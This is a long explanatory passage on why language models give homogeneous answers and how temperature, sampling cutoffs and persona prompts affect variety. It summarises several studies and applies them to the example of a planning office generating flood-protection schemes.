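A set of answers can also vary merely because people are unsure, as when one person names a different colour for "optimism" every time. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to distinguish this from disagreement, where people each stick to a different colour. They asked each of 150 simulated people twice for the colour that goes with each of 199 words. Their score is high when answers differ more between people than between one person's two attempts. Human participants in an earlier study scored 15.82, and every model scored far lower.

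Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In each pair, one model had received preference training and the other had received less or none. Preference training lowered the score by about half a point on average, although it raised the Gemma models' scores at higher temperatures. The average drop is small compared with the human score, and most of the gap between models and people already existed before preference training. That earlier gap fits with the Olmo result that training a model to copy examples can reduce variety before preference training starts. It also fits with pooling, since nothing in a pooled distribution keeps one simulated person's answers consistent.

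Simulated people also judged which of two animals or politicians is more similar to a third. Pairs of them disagreed at least about as often as pairs of real people do, but the disagreements rarely sorted them into groups with different concepts. Real people's concepts divide more for politicians than for animals, but the models mostly showed no such increase. The models were old and small and the tasks were simple, so the numbers probably don't apply to current systems. The distinction between random disagreement and consistent differences in view still applies, and five plans that differ at random are less useful to a council than five that each follow a consistent view of the problem.

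### Why temperature acts on tokens and not on plans

A model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where T is the temperature. This is the same as raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling. As T approaches 0, the software always takes the likeliest token.

Raising the temperature would undo much of the narrowing if the software could apply it to whole plans. After post-training with β at 0.2, the floodwall, wetland, buyout and barriers had probabilities of 74%, 20%, 5% and 0.9%. A temperature of 2 would turn these into 53%, 28%, 14% and 6%, or 3.1 effective plans. But the software has no list of plans, so it flattens the probabilities for each token in the draft instead. Most token choices have nothing to do with which scheme the city builds, and many of the rest are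 between "floodwall", "levee" and "embankment", which changes the wording but not the scheme.

In a draft of 500 tokens, suppose one token settles the scheme, and its four options have the probabilities above. At each of the other 499 positions, one token is right and has a probability of 99.9%, and a thousand wrong tokens have a probability of one in a million each. These numbers are invented, but they show how the risk of a wrong token grows.

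| Temperature | Chance of barriers where the scheme is settled | Chance of a wrong token elsewhere | Wrong tokens expected in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.8% | 1% | 5 |
| 1.5 | 3.3% | 9% | 45 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 50% | 250 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 doubles the chance of the rare scheme and multiplies the wrong tokens by ten. At 2, half the draft is rubbish and the barriers are still rarer than they were before post-training. Real drafts can go wrong faster, because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including any wrong tokens.

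Developers limit the damage by cutting off unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the cutoff removes the thousand wrong tokens, as intended. But where the draft chooses a scheme, the floodwall and the wetland already add up to 94%, so the same cutoff also removes the buyout and the barriers, and sampling more drafts would not bring them back.

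### Tests of temperature

For *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story" and generated 100 stories at each of seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, sampling from only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. The embeddings of stories generated at high temperatures mostly overlapped with those of stories generated at lower ones. A higher temperature made an unusual story more likely to appear in a small sample, but it didn't produce stories in a new region of the embedding space.

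They also had 36 people rate stories on five-point scales. Each extra unit of temperature raised novelty by about 0.3 points and lowered coherence by about 0.24. Both effects were barely statistically significant, and raters often disagreed. Going from the lowest temperature to the highest would therefore raise novelty by about 0.6 points and lower coherence by about half a point. These results come from one prompt and one model that is now old.

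Newer tests on stories found a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried every combination of five temperatures between 0.2 and 1.0 and four top-p settings on OLMo models. Top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature appreciably affected only the model trained by supervised fine-tuning, whose self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9. Even then, judges rarely found its stories closer to a human story. One explanation is that later post-training concentrates probability on so few options that rescaling the probabilities does little. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, had described RLHF models as skewed towards likelier answers and often badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities no longer match how often they are right.

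*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compared the ordinary instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained to write more varied stories. Even at a temperature of 1.2, the ordinary model's stories were less varied than the retrained model's at 0.8. Raising the retrained model's temperature made its names, style and tone slightly more varied but hardly changed its range of genres. In the flood plans, the closest equivalent to genre is the choice of scheme.

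Karouzos and colleagues found that lowering the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, with a looser top-p setting, reduced its variety by 11% on average, compared with the 62% that the Think model lost by copying examples. Deng and colleagues found that raising GPT-4o's temperature did not close its gap with people.

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 increased variety, with 15 samples per question. Having the model reason in a mixture of languages at 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0, so raising the temperature was an inefficient way to get it. Murthy and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt did more than changing the temperature, and on their similarity task a higher temperature slightly lowered the score.

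Raising the temperature can also fail to add variety in long exchanges. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested models conversing with one another at different temperatures. Within a conversation, the discussion generally moved furthest at middle settings and less at zero and at the highest setting. The paper's explanation for the highest setting is that a conversation that has lost coherence can no longer develop a distinct line of thought. Separate runs at a temperature of zero still differed, and for two models they differed more than at some higher settings, because each run had its own starting point and history.

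A planning office that wants five schemes could reasonably use a moderate temperature, draw more drafts than it needs, and discard the duplicates. With the probabilities from the worked example, it would need about 20 drafts on average to see one buyout and about 109 to see the barriers. Temperature would also scatter the plans' rainfall figures around those in the old table. The council might mistake that scatter for disagreement between independent engineers.

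## What persona and role prompts change in a model's answers

A persona prompt changes the model's input, whereas temperature changes how tokens are sampled. The model predicts each token of its answer from the whole prompt, including a sentence such as "You are a housing officer" at the top. The weights don't change, so the persona only affects how likely the model is to give each of the answers it could already give.

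### How a role shifts the odds

It helps to imagine the model as a mixture of writers. If w stands for a kind of writer, the probability of a plan is

p(plan | prompt) = Σ p(w | prompt) × p(plan | w)

where the sum runs over all kinds of writer. A persona prompt changes the first factor, which is how much each kind of writer counts, and leaves the second alone. A real network contains no list of writers, so this is a simplification. It is close, though, to the view of Marks, Lindsey and Olah that the trained Assistant is one of many characters a model can simulate.

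Suppose three kinds of writer account for the aligned model's flood plans, with these invented numbers:

| Kind of writer | Weight, no persona | Weight, housing-officer prompt | Floodwall | Wetland | Buyout | Barriers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 80% | 10% | 85% | 12% | 2% | 1% |
| Ecologist | 15% | 5% | 35% | 60% | 4% | 1% |
| Housing officer | 5% | 85% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0% |

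Without a persona, the model proposes a floodwall 75% of the time, a wetland 19%, a buyout 5% and barriers 1%, nearly the same shares as the post-trained model in the earlier example. The housing-officer prompt raises the buyout to 51%, whereas a temperature of 2 raised it only to 14%. The prompt also cuts barriers from 1% to 0.2%, because a persona makes some options rarer as it makes others more common. A scheme that none of the writers would propose stays at zero under every persona.

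### Ordinary people and famous founders

Researchers first found useful personas by trial and error. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) compared ways of prompting a model for product ideas. According to Deng and colleagues, the two methods that added the most variety were assigning a persona such as Steve Jobs and having the model list short ideas and revise them before writing them up. No theory explained why these prompts worked, so it was unclear which personas to choose or whether combining the two methods would add more variety.

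Deng and colleagues proposed that a persona helps by giving each session its own starting point. If so, variety should depend on how far apart the personas are in the model's training text, not on whether someone like Steve Jobs was creative. Famous innovators may be close together because people write about them together. The researchers therefore predicted that a random set of ordinary people would produce more variety than a list of famous creators.

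To test this, they had 99 people and 99 fresh GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one at a time. They had recruited 121 people online and dropped 22 who might have been getting help because they spent more than a tenth of their time on other screens. Two further sets of 99 sessions gave GPT-4o a different persona in each session. One set used well-known figures from the fitness business, such as the founders of Lululemon and CrossFit. The other used invented people drawn at random from a public collection of over 200,000, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

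| Source of the ideas | Distinct combinations among 990 ideas | Categories covered by ten first ideas | New categories per idea within a session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.71 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, fitness founders | 164 | 12.32 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.05 | 0.88 |

In the coding scheme described earlier, a combination is an area of fitness, a psychological need and a product form. Ordinary personas more than doubled the number of combinations, so that the model matched people. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 only increased the number from 89 to 97, and at 2.0 much of the text was garbled. The gain from ordinary personas came from the first ideas, which differed between sessions about as much as they did between people.

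The founders did worse, as predicted, but besides being more famous than the ordinary personas, they all came from one industry, while the ordinary personas came from many fields. This matters when a planning office chooses a set of personas, because its engineer, ecologist and drainage manager all work on floods, which makes them more like the founders than like the ink chemist and the retired politician.

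Deng and colleagues also left open how variety relates to usefulness and feasibility. Some of the ink chemist's ideas may have been unusual because they would not help anyone trying to get fit, but a count of distinct combinations counts them the same as useful ones.

### Why a persona narrows its own list

Ordinary personas lowered the rate at which a session reached new categories from 1.02 to 0.88 per idea, or about one fewer category over ten ideas. Psychologists call this *fixation*, meaning that early ideas constrain later ones. It happens in people, and Deng and colleagues argue that something similar happens in a language model because it writes each idea with all the earlier ones in its input.

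The mixture of writers shows why. If the model proposes a buyout without any persona, that text is evidence about who is writing. Housing officers produce most of the buyouts, so the weight on the housing officer rises from 5% to 58%, and the next plan will lean towards other things housing officers write about. A first idea therefore acts like a persona that nobody chose. A deliberate persona adds to this effect because the instruction stays in the input for the whole session.

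The second experiment tried to reduce this with *chain-of-thought prompting*, which means having a model write out intermediate steps. The model listed ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from each other, and then wrote one sentence on each. The researchers gave 83 people a similar procedure and compared their sessions with an equal number from the model.

| 83 sessions, 830 ideas | Combinations, one idea at a time | Combinations, titles first |
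| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 196 | 184 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 85 | 152 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

The revised procedure raised the rate of new categories from 1.02 to 1.35 without a persona and from 0.88 to 1.07 with one. It had no measurable effect on people. Personas and titles together gave 22% more combinations than people produced unaided, which fits the idea that personas vary the starting points and the list of titles keeps each session from settling too soon.

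However, the procedure both asked for revision and had the model produce all ten ideas in one go instead of one at a time. When Deng and colleagues applied the revision step to ideas the model had already written one by one, the gains were much smaller. Combinations rose from 85 to 103 without personas and from 190 to 203 with them, and the persona sessions no longer showed a significant drop in fixation. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from sketching many options before elaborating any of them. An office should probably ask each persona for a list of one-line schemes first and then have it write up the ones worth pursuing, instead of asking for full plans one at a time.

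Whether the model beat people also depends on the measure. GPT-4o with both prompts did better than people on combinations of categories, but it covered 27 of the 28 single categories and people covered all 28. On an embedding measure of how far each idea lies from the average of the rest, people scored 11.6 and the model 10.1. The category counts are the better guide because embeddings tend to exaggerate human variety. Even so, the model's result is closer to a draw with paid online participants than to a clear win.

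### The same test on newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated the experiments on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same personas and the same labels.

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories in ten first ideas, no persona | 14.29 | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| Categories in ten first ideas, ordinary personas | | 14.05 | 14.11 | 13.05 |
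| Combinations, no persona | 208 | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Combinations, ordinary personas | | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Combinations, personas and titles first | | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Ten copies of a single idea would cover three categories, one for each dimension, so the figure of 4.22 means that ten fresh sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol opened with close to the same product each time. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that newer post-training concentrates a model on fewer starting points because it emphasizes reliability and following instructions.

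Personas restored most of the missing variety. With ordinary personas, the first ideas of all three models covered between 13 and 14 categories, although GPT-5.6 Sol stayed slightly below people. Personas therefore add more when a model's default variety is lower, and an office using a recent model has more to gain from them than the GPT-4o results suggest. Fixation remained with ordinary personas, and the rate of new categories was 0.68 on Gemini and 0.82 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

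Listing titles first did not spread the starting points on Gemini, and without personas it narrowed them from 9.14 categories to 7.11. The advantage of personas of ordinary people over those of famous founders also shrank on the newer models. On GPT-5.6 Sol the two kinds of persona gave equally varied first ideas, and the average distance between ideas was slightly larger with the founders. Deng and colleagues speculate that models that follow instructions better take on any persona more fully, so the choice between these two kinds matters less.

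### Story plots

Other researchers found a similar pattern in fiction. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, people wrote short stories with or without plot ideas from a language model, and the stories written with the model's help were more alike. In *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation* (2025), Wan and Kalman replaced the single plot prompt with ten personas that had different cultural backgrounds, thinking styles and favourite genres, and kept the rest of that design. They collected 300 plots.

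Plots from the same persona had an average embedding similarity of 0.92, and plots from different personas 0.20. The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of distinct plots. If every pair had exactly the average similarity for its type, ten plots from one persona would count as about 1.5 distinct plots, while one plot from each of ten personas would count as 8.8. Using all 300 plots, thirty per persona, would raise the count only to about 15. An office with ten personas would therefore gain far more variety from one plan each than from a long list from any one of them.

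People who wrote stories from this pool of plots produced work as varied as that of people who wrote without help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), apparently another version of the same paper, concludes that the original experiment lost variety because everyone was given similar plots, not because they collaborated with AI. This matters for a council that amends the plans it receives, because its final scheme will probably reflect how varied the drafts were.

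Part of that variety came from the researchers, however, because they chose the ten descriptions that the model turned into plots. A persona with a favourite genre is close to an instruction to write in that genre, and genre strongly affects an embedding. A persona that prefers buyouts would work in the same way.

### Five professions and a milk frother

A planning office is more likely to use professions than invented biographies. Feng, Hélie and Panchal (2025), in *Enhancing design concept diversity*, tested five professions: mechanical engineer, chemical engineer, computer scientist, biologist and psychologist. They gave three models seven design problems, such as frothing milk and making drinking fountains accessible to everyone, and compared three ways of using the professions.

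In *parallel* prompting, each profession gets its own prompt, with no information about the others. In *collective* prompting, one prompt asks for designs that combine the knowledge of all five professions. In *sequential* prompting, each profession in turn revises the previous one's designs. Every method produced 25 designs per problem. The same model then summarised each design in five professional terms, and the researchers scored the variety of the 125 terms with a determinant, a number that falls to zero if any two terms are identical and grows as the terms become less similar.

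Parallel prompting gave more variety than no persona on all three models. The researchers had expected sequential prompting to do best, but even its best ordering only matched parallel prompting. Collective prompting gave the least variety of the three methods, so asking one model to be an engineer, an ecologist and a housing officer at once is likely to give an office one blended plan instead of three distinct ones.

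The mechanical engineer persona's five milk frothers differed in how they froth the milk, using electromagnets, ultrasound, steam, a spinning disk and an air pump. The psychologist persona's designs differed in the user's experience, and included a comfortable handle, a calming frothing station, a frother that shares recipes over Wi-Fi, and one that plays nostalgic music. A housing officer persona might likewise propose plans that differ in who has to move but leave the engineering vague.

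The sequences show that the score, which is built on professional terms, can count new vocabulary as variety even when a buyer would see the same product. One sequence began with the computer scientist's "AI-Assisted Frother". After the biologist, the psychologist and the mechanical engineer had reworked it, it was an "Adaptive Gear-Controlled Cognitive AI Frother". Each step added the vocabulary of the latest profession, and the terms matched that profession's textbooks more closely than the textbooks of the earlier professions. Feng and colleagues asked the model to use each profession's knowledge and then counted professional terms, so their result shows that the prompts worked as instructed but is weaker evidence of how many different products the model proposed.

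### Whether a detailed persona helps

Some personas are a paragraph long. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether more detail produces more distinctive answers by comparing detailed personas with shortened versions. For example, they shortened "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" to "a PR manager". They paired both versions of 100 personas with 100 creative writing prompts and ran them on Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

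Short personas worked about as well as detailed ones. One measure was how far a compression program could shrink the pooled answers, since repetitive text shrinks more. DeepSeek's answers shrank by a factor of 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. A simple length limit with no persona gave 2.29. The score on the one measure meant to capture meaning was 0.58 in all three conditions without a length limit, so the personas changed the wording without detectably changing how similar the content was.

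These figures don't show an office how much ten personas would vary the answers to one question, because each set contained answers to 100 different prompts and most of its variety comes from the questions. Two other findings are more relevant. Answers to the same prompt from the detailed and the short version of a persona had an average embedding similarity of 0.79, and similarity rose with the length of the prompt (a rank correlation of 0.36). Kambhatla and colleagues interpret this as detailed instructions overriding the persona, which is plausible, though a moderate correlation can't prove it. A flood brief with a budget, a site plan and a list of legal constraints is a very detailed instruction, so personas may change the answers less than they do for "suggest a fitness product".

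### Persona collapse

Answers from a large set of personas could still bunch together. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *persona collapse* in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They randomly combined 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, social class and hobbies, into 2,000 personas and kept the 1,144 that were complete and consistent. Eight models, mostly open ones with 4 to 32 billion parameters, took on each persona to answer a 44-question personality test, respond to 131 moral scenarios and write three self-introductions. The researchers compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

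They used several measures because simulated personas can differ from real people in several ways. To compute *coverage*, they drew a ball around each real person's answers, large enough to reach a few of that person's nearest neighbours, and counted the share of balls that contained at least one simulated persona. The *Hopkins statistic* measures clumping, and is about 0.5 for a random scatter and approaches 1 when the points form tight clusters. *Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in. The last column below is the effective number of options used on a five-point question, from 1 if everyone gives the same answer to 5 if all the options are equally common.

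| Personality test | Coverage | Clumping | Independent directions | Options in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama further trained to play literary characters, answered "3" to 84% of the questions regardless of its assigned persona. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, gave varied and evenly spread answers, but almost none resembled a real person's. It also barely followed its personas. Three self-introductions it wrote as the same persona differed almost as much as those it wrote as different personas, so most of the variety was noise.

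Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 gave the models little extra coverage and made their clumping worse. Collapse also depended on the task, so an office can't assume that a model that plays varied characters in one exercise will do so in another. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, yet on 17 of the 131 moral scenarios all 1,144 of its personas gave the same rating. CoSER-Llama-8B used more of the scale than any other model on the moral scenarios.

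On the moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences in ratings. In the self-introductions, models mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. That would matter for the buyout, because money and class probably influence a family's feelings about moving more than nationality does, and a model may leave them out.

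Models that followed their personas closely tended to exaggerate them. In every model whose personality scores tracked the assigned traits well, personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by more than six standard deviations, and by 13.7 in Qwen3-32B. Xiao and colleagues' comparison with the differences of 0.1 to 0.5 typical between groups of people is too harsh, because typical groups, such as men and women, are not sorted by the trait itself. If scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people on a trait already differ by about four standard deviations. By that standard, the gap of 13.7 is still exaggerated, but the gap of 4.2 in Qwen3-4B is not.

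This finding and the fitness-product result, where random personas matched people for variety, can both be true because the studies measured different things. Deng and colleagues tested whether sessions with personas covered a wider range of ideas than sessions without them. Xiao and colleagues tested whether a simulated crowd's answers are distributed like a real crowd's, comparing the simulated crowd with people rather than with the same models without personas. A persona can push a model to a new idea without making it answer as such a person would. The collapse study is also limited because it included none of the leading proprietary models, and its personas came from many countries while its human participants came from one.

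### Whether a persona speaks for a group

Personas often name a social group, and the answers may then look as if members of that group had been consulted. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five models write self-descriptions and social media profiles as members of 15 groups defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. Self-descriptions by nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were more alike than those by other personas and used more words that marked the group. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts by Hispanic personas weren't, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups.

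The researchers also varied the form of the prompt, crossing three ways of assigning a role (telling the model who it is, asking it to think of such a person, or writing an interview for it to continue) with three ways of indicating the person's demographic group. The interview format, and names such as "Ms. Garcia" in place of labels such as "a Hispanic woman", led to fewer stereotypes and brought survey answers closer to those of real respondents. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, so larger models don't always simulate people better.

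More recently, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, asked GPT-5.2 to rate how offensive comments were on a five-point scale and compared its average ratings with those of people in three age groups. They repeated each method 20 times and counted how often its confidence interval contained the group's real average, which should happen about 90% of the time if the method is sound.

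| Method, offensiveness ratings | Intervals that contained the group's real average |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, no persona | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2, persona of the group | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.2, a few rated examples | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.2 corrected with a limited number of human ratings | 95.0% |

The persona did barely better than no persona, and for people aged 35 to 49 it missed every time. It had the smallest average error on individual ratings, but it was wrong about what the groups thought overall. It did much better on politeness, capturing the average rating for people over 50 in 85% of trials. The last row matters most for a council. A tenants' organiser persona can suggest objections that nobody in the office had thought of, but the council can learn far more about what tenants want from a few answers by actual tenants.

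### What a persona cannot supply

Deng and colleagues describe a persona as "a sampling cue, not a transfer of human cognitive ability". Prompting a model to answer as a hydrologist makes it more likely to produce text like a hydrologist's. This can bring out knowledge the model wouldn't use by default, which is probably why the designs in Feng and colleagues' study moved closer to the textbooks of whichever profession the prompt named. The prompt can't add a fact missing from the training text or an ability the model never acquired, such as running a correct hydraulic calculation.

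Feng and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that found personas had little effect on performance in standard language tasks. They also cite a 2025 paper by Luz de Araujo and Roth, which found that personas made answers more variable, even on questions with objectively correct answers. Kambhatla and colleagues note some evidence of improvement in particular domains but call the overall evidence inconclusive. For the design storm, greater variability without greater accuracy is a disadvantage, because the persona that sounds most like a hydrologist would be no more likely to be right.

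An office that wants the model to use particular knowledge has to put it in the prompt, such as the latest gauge readings, the bills from the last wall, or the reasons households gave for refusing an earlier offer. With the gauge readings, the model can work out a better design storm whether or not it is given a hydrologist persona.

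## Choosing a set of personas that spreads the answers

A planning office that wants five different plans can't choose its five personas by judging each one separately. An ecologist and a river biologist might each improve on the plain prompt and still propose the same wetland. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing 99 personas at random from a very large collection, but chance matters more with only five draws. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead look for the best set of a given size for a fixed task and model.

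### Personas as points

The method starts by embedding each persona description, so that similar descriptions lie close together. Moon and colleagues began with a pool of 997 short descriptions from a public collection. They measured the distance between two personas in three ways: one minus the embedding similarity, the straight-line distance, and the *Mahalanobis distance*, which they used for their main results. The Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the pool varies along it, so an unusual difference counts for more than a common one.

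The 997 descriptions amount to only about ten distinct personas by the Vendi score. Moon and colleagues chose sets of five, which is below that number and small enough for people to check the answers by hand.

### Coverage and dispersion

There are two reasonable ideas of what a well-spread set is. A set has good *coverage* if nearly everyone in the pool is close to one of its members. For a set S drawn from a pool of N personas, with distance d and a radius r,

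F_cov(S) = (number of personas p in the pool with min over s in S of d(p, s) ≤ r) / N

Choosing the radius r by hand would be arbitrary, so the algorithm finds the smallest r at which some set of five personas covers 90% of the pool, then picks the set that covers the most at that radius.

A set has good *dispersion* if even its two most similar members are far apart:

F_disp(S) = min over all pairs s ≠ s′ in S of d(s, s′)

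The aim is to maximize this smallest distance, so the problem is called max-min dispersion. The average distance would be a worse target because four near-identical personas and one distant one could still score fairly well.

Suppose the office has five personas and can use two of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose their embeddings lie on a line, with the civil engineer at 0, the drainage manager at 1, the town planner at 2, the housing officer at 5 and the tenants' organiser at 6.

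| Objective | Personas chosen | Share of the pool within 1 of a chosen persona | Distance between the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Drainage manager and housing officer | 100% | 4 |
| Dispersion | Civil engineer and tenants' organiser | 80% | 6 |

Selecting for coverage gives a typical member of each group (the tenants' organiser would do as well as the housing officer). Selecting for dispersion gives the two extremes, neither of which is close to the town planner. An office that wanted a representative panel would prefer the coverage pair, but the dispersion pair seems better for getting unusual plans.

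Both problems are hard in general, but with 997 personas and sets of five a computer can solve them exactly. For dispersion, the algorithm links the two most distant personas in the pool, then the next most distant pair, and so on, until five personas are all linked to each other. Those five are the best set, because the algorithm would have finished linking any better set earlier.

### Selecting personas or writing new ones

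A pool of ordinary descriptions limits how far apart the five chosen personas can be, so Moon and colleagues also had a language model write new ones. This gives four methods, because coverage and dispersion can each be used with the original pool or the enlarged one.

To enlarge the pool, they divided the embedding space into 1,024 cells and aimed for personas from every cell that the model can reach. At each step, the sampler picks an occupied cell at random and the model writes a persona. If the new persona falls in the same cell, it can replace the one already there, and if it falls in an empty cell, that cell is added to the list of occupied cells. The method is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, in which a random walk with an acceptance rule draws samples from a chosen distribution. It raised the share of occupied cells from 62.3% to 96.5% and enlarged the pool to 8,553 personas.

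They enlarged the pool for dispersion with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly draws five personas at random and keeps the one farthest from its nearest neighbour and the one in the emptiest region. The model receives written feedback on these scores and rewrites each persona kept. A new persona joins the pool if it clearly beats its parent on both scores or ranks in the top quarter of the pool on both. The resulting pool had only 1,869 personas, but they spread much further out.

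| Five personas chosen by | Share of the pool covered | Smallest distance between two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw from the original pool | 58.9% | 13.7 |
| Coverage, original pool | 90.1% | 10.5 |
| Dispersion, original pool | 0.5% | 21.0 |
| Coverage, pool enlarged by sampling | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| Dispersion, pool enlarged by evolution | 0.2% | 24.4 |

The 0.5% in the third row is five people out of 997. The five most widely separated personas are outliers by construction, and they had nobody near them but themselves. A larger pool did not produce a more widely separated five, because when the researchers applied dispersion to the 8,553 sampled personas, the smallest distance was 21.0, the same as with the original 997.

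### Results on unusual uses for objects

Distant personas may not give different answers, so Moon and colleagues tested this with the *Alternative Uses Task*, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object such as a fork or a tin can. For each of seven objects, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, produced 25 uses, five from each of five personas. With the plain prompt, it also produced 25 uses per object, five from each of five separate runs. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds.

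Evolved personas raised the variety of the uses by 78.8% over the plain prompt and by 64.3% over five personas drawn at random. They also raised originality by 26.1% over the plain prompt, and 98.5% of the uses were valid. Originality is the average distance from each use to the closest one in a list of common uses.

The variety figure needs some care because a small increase in spread can produce a large increase in volume. The researchers reduced the embeddings to five dimensions and measured the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the uses. Stretching that shape by 12% in every direction would increase its volume by about 76%. The average cosine distance between uses rose by only 14%.

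| Gemma-4-31B, seven objects | Volume | Average cosine distance | Distinct categories per valid use | Usefulness (1 to 5) | Valid uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain prompt | 1.42 | 0.188 | 0.29 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.202 | 0.33 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| Dispersion, original pool | 1.96 | 0.202 | 0.36 | 4.23 | 98.6% |
| Dispersion, evolved pool | 2.53 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
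| Nonsense personas | 3.14 | 0.233 | 0.38 | 4.02 | 69.3% |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.216 | 0.56 | 3.59 | 93.0% |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 0.179 | 0.50 | 3.38 | 96.8% |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.197 | 0.58 | 3.38 | 97.9% |

People grouped the uses into categories by hand, and this column is probably the easiest to interpret. With 25 valid uses, 0.29 means about seven kinds of use and 0.43 means about eleven. The improvement is real but smaller than the volume suggests. On the three objects that also had human answers, people scored 0.74 and the evolved personas 0.41. The embedding measures gave the opposite ranking, with an average cosine distance of 0.149 for people and 0.214 for the evolved personas.

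Choosing five personas carefully from the original pool gave the same average cosine distance as drawing them at random, and only slightly more categories. Most of the benefit came from writing new, stranger personas. These made the answers slightly less useful, as rated by a separate language model whose ratings agreed only moderately with people's.

In the nonsense condition, the researchers replaced the content words of a persona with made-up words. The answers scored higher than the evolved personas' answers on both embedding measures, even after the researchers deleted the made-up words from the answers. But almost a third of the answers were invalid. Without the validity check and the categories, nonsense personas would look like a good way to get varied proposals.

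Two stronger alternatives also beat the evolved personas on categories, but both lowered usefulness much more. One wrote new personas for each task, and the other was a prompt that defined a creative use and asked for one. Evolved personas need no further work for each new task, so an office could use the same five for a flood plan, a bus timetable and a library budget. Adding them to the creativity prompt also made its answers more varied with no further loss of usefulness.

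### Results on open-ended requests

The results on *Infinity-Chat*, a benchmark of open-ended requests, are more relevant to the office because a flood plan is longer than a use for a fork. Moon and colleagues picked five of the benchmark's requests by hand and collected 50 answers to each, ten per persona.

| Infinity-Chat | Average embedding similarity | Vendi score, out of 50 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
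| Plain prompt | 0.946 | 1.39 |
| Random personas | 0.864 | 2.17 |
| Evolved personas | 0.798 | 2.81 |

Five random personas account for slightly more than half of the improvement on both measures, and the evolved set adds the rest. The evolved set is worth having, but an office that can't run an evolutionary search can still use the random ones.

On average, answers from different personas were farther apart than answers from the same persona, by 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. The choice of persona therefore mattered almost twice as much in the evolved set. Even so, 50 answers from that set counted as fewer than three distinct ones, so five personas may not be able to fill five plan slots with different schemes.

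### What the guarantees cover

Moon and colleagues prove that the selection algorithms find the best possible set of personas, and that the sampler eventually reaches every reachable cell and gives each an equal share. The evolutionary search has no such proof. Moon and colleagues state that all of the guarantees apply to the personas, not the answers, and they don't assume that personas further apart in embedding space give answers that are further apart.

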